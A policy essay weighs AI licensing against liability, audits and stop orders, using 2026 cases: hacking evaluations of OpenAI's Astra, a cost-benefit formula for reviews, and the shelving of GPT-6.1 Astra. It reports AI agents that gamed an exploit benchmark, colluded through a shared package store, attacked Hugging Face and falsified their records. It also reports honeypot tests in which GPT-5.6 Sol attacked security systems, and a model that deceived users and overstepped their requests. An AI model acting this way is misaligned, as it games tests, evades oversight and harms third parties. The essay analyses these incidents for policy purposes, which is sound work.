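Opponents of AI licensing argue that no test can predict what a model will do in the world, which would make a license based on such a test unreliable. Drug approval has had a similar problem. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it modestly slowed tumor growth. A later trial did not show that it extended patients' lives, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the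 market for 12 years before the FDA withdrew its approval for a similar reason. In both cases the agency had relied on an indirect measure instead of the result patients cared about. An AI benchmark is also indirect, because it measures performance on test problems and not the damage an attacker could do.

Governments have been able to test models before release since at least 2024, when a developer cooperates. That year, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model for abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, with each institute running its own tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The exercise could not show whether the results predicted harm.

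The evidence on hacking is now much better. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" means that a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind this conclusion. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs website code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate tests led by experts,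 it broke through the defenses of a hardened browser.

Only 25 days passed between the two announcements, so a 30-day government review of hacking ability seems feasible, though OpenAI knew its model well and had probably started earlier. Biological dangers are harder to test because testers can't build a weapon to check whether its design works.

Predicting whether a model will do something harmful that nobody asked for is even harder. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Mythos 5 and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, yet agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so its low count in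 the tests was poor evidence that it would behave well elsewhere.

After the break-in, OpenAI designed "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard hacking task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The tests detect the behavior that had caused trouble in July, but OpenAI wrote them after it knew what to look for. Four weeks later, the company shelved Astra's successor over other kinds of bad behavior. Regulators' tests could also miss behavior they didn't know to look for, and approving one version would tell them little about the next.

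### When a review pays for itself

Some of these disagreements come down to a short calculation. Suppose officials review every frontier model before release. Let *C* be the cost of one review, including the value that people lose while they wait. Let *H* be the harm that a dangerous model would do, and *d* the probability that the review stops the harm when it would otherwise occur. If *p* is the chance that a given model would cause the harm without a review, then the review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *H*. It pays when

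*p* > *C* / (*d* × *H*).

The figures in the table are only illustrations.

| Case | Cost of review (*C*) | Chance of stopping the harm (*d*) | Size of harm (*H*) | Review pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500 million | 50% | $100 billion | 1% |
| Cheaper review | $50 million | 50% | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Weak tests | $500 million | 5% | $100 billion | 10% |
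| Smaller harm | $500 million | 50% | $1 billion | 100%, so it never pays |
| Harm on the scale of a pandemic | $500 million | 50% | $10 trillion | 0.01% |

The result depends mostly on the size of the harm, which varies by a factor of 10,000, while the other inputs vary by a factor of ten. Two people who agree about the cost of delay and the quality of the tests can still disagree about licensing if one is thinking of ordinary hacking and the other of an engineered pandemic.

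High enough stakes seem to justify almost anything under the formula, but they can also make delay more harmful, for instance if the delayed model would have helped to develop a vaccine. And if the tests cannot detect the danger at all, *d* is zero and the review is worthless however large the harm. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations for governments, accepts a version of the high-stakes argument. It concludes that nearly any measure that slightly improves the outcome is worth taking, because there is a distinct possibility that AI will soon change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But its recommendations begin with reporting rules and powers to gather information, which are cheap and delay nothing.

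The chance of harm in the formula has to exclude dangers the developer would have caught anyway. Suppose 2% of frontier models are dangerous when training ends. If companies' own checks stop three-quarters of those, 0.5% remain, and the review in the starting case isn't worthwhile. If the checks stop only a quarter, 1.5% remain, and the review is worthwhile. The debate over whether developers can judge their own products is therefore partly about how large this remaining share is.

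The value of a review also depends on how a company releases its model. Suppose a stop order against a model behind an API would prevent 90% of the $100 billion harm by cutting off access. A review could then save only the remaining $10 billion, so the chance of harm would have to exceed 10% for the review to be worth its cost. With downloadable weights, a stop order prevents almost nothing, so that threshold stays near 1%. On these numbers, a ban that still let governments license powerful open-weight models would lose much less than a complete ban.

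Liability is a good substitute for review only when the harm is fairly small. A large developer can pay for $1 billion in damage, and that prospect gives it a reason to be careful, but it could not pay for a pandemic. Since a company cannot lose more than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for a $10 trillion disaster than for one just large enough to bankrupt it. Compensation also does nothing for people who have died. Supporters of liability can reply that insurers and investors demand precautions before anything goes wrong, but insurers usually cap what they pay, so they have little reason to worry about the largest disasters.

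### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The evaluation group METR later investigated what happened.

In some tasks the flaw was impossible to exploit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but according to their reasoning logs, they wrongly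 expected the scoring program to check their methods. On 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July.

A license to release models would not have covered this test. One of the models involved was an internal OpenAI model not offered to customers. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the test began the day Axios reported that the government had given a "green light" to the public launch of GPT-5.6, after something close to a release review. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, officials could have been right to approve the product and still have missed the danger in internal testing.

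A license for internal use would fit the case better. OpenAI now requires its models to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before employees may use them, and a regulator could require the same. But OpenAI's engineers had overlooked the weakness in the package store, and visiting officials might have overlooked it too. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and a co-author (2025) argue for regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model. The government could then require secure test environments at all times without making anyone wait for permission, and a ban on licensing would still allow this.

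The other tools a ban leaves in place would have helped mainly after the event. Disclosure rules tied to a release don't cover an unreleased model. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these can only cover risks the company has noticed.

Incident reports address the problem more directly, though it is unclear whether California's law would have required one. Most of its reporting categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report under that category, because the agents studied how to falsify their own records and succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The report would still have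 come too late to stop the attack, since even a 72-hour deadline counted from 11 July would have ended on 14 July.

METR's outside investigation of OpenAI produced a far more detailed report than any disclosure law requires. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, though it gave METR free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. But OpenAI had invited the investigators, chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies or a later compromise of OpenAI's systems. METR stands by its conclusions but says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgments in drafting.

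If audits were compulsory, auditors would not need a developer's invitation. That alone would not make them independent, because under Illinois's law the developer pays the auditor. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors in such a system to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and argues that federal conflict-of-interest rules could prevent this. METR has also asked for deeper investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, investigators would search training data for similar incidents and test how a model behaves when developers remove parts of that data. Few companies would grant such access unless the law required it.

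Liability fits this case fairly well, because Hugging Face is an identifiable victim and OpenAI was running the agents itself. Some proposals would weaken liability in other cases. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification by private bodies, which would protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. That protection would not have covered OpenAI's own test.

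Officials could have stopped the attack with an order only if they had learned of it and acted within about a day. An order could have been useful afterward, by forbidding similar tests until OpenAI had secured its systems. OpenAI did this voluntarily, pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks and holding back certain larger runs until late August. The FRONTIER Act would allow such an order, but officials might have struggled to show an imminent catastrophic risk after a break-in at one company.

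### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond users' requests without checking with them. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a trait OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

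The best recent evidence for relying on developers is that OpenAI found a problem before release and gave up a product without any known government order. It probably understood the fault better than an agency would have. A licensing requirement might have worked less well, because the review most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge would test only for listed abilities, such as hacking. A model can pass that test and still deceive its users.

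However, the decision came at an unusual time. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training a week earlier, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The government's testing framework was secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had expressed a view. A company with less scrutiny or less money might have released the model.

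Developers also disagree about how much caution they need. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to avoid scandals but also to keep releasing products. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico in June that no "specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally".

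Suppose OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, under a ban on licensing. Disclosure laws would have required a report on the model, but the report might have contained little information. Bullock notes that xAI meets California's requirement for a safety framework with a brief, general description of its practices. An auditor could have criticized the release but not prevented it. Customers could have sued over any losses. Officials with a stop power like the FRONTIER Act's would have had to show that a deceptive model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult before it had harmed anyone.

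California can also fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which gives the company's promises some legal force. But OpenAI (2026) distinguishes the framework it publishes to meet legal requirements from internal practices that go further. If the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is one of those internal practices, releasing the model would not have broken a promise that California could enforce.

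Legislators could narrow that gap without creating a license. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues certain frontier training runs. It admitted that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A law could make each developer publish the standard of behavior its models must meet, have an outsider check the evidence, and impose a large fine for releasing a model that falls short. Most bans on licensing would permit this rule because the company would not have to wait for an official's approval. But the developer would still write the standard, and a careless one could set it low.
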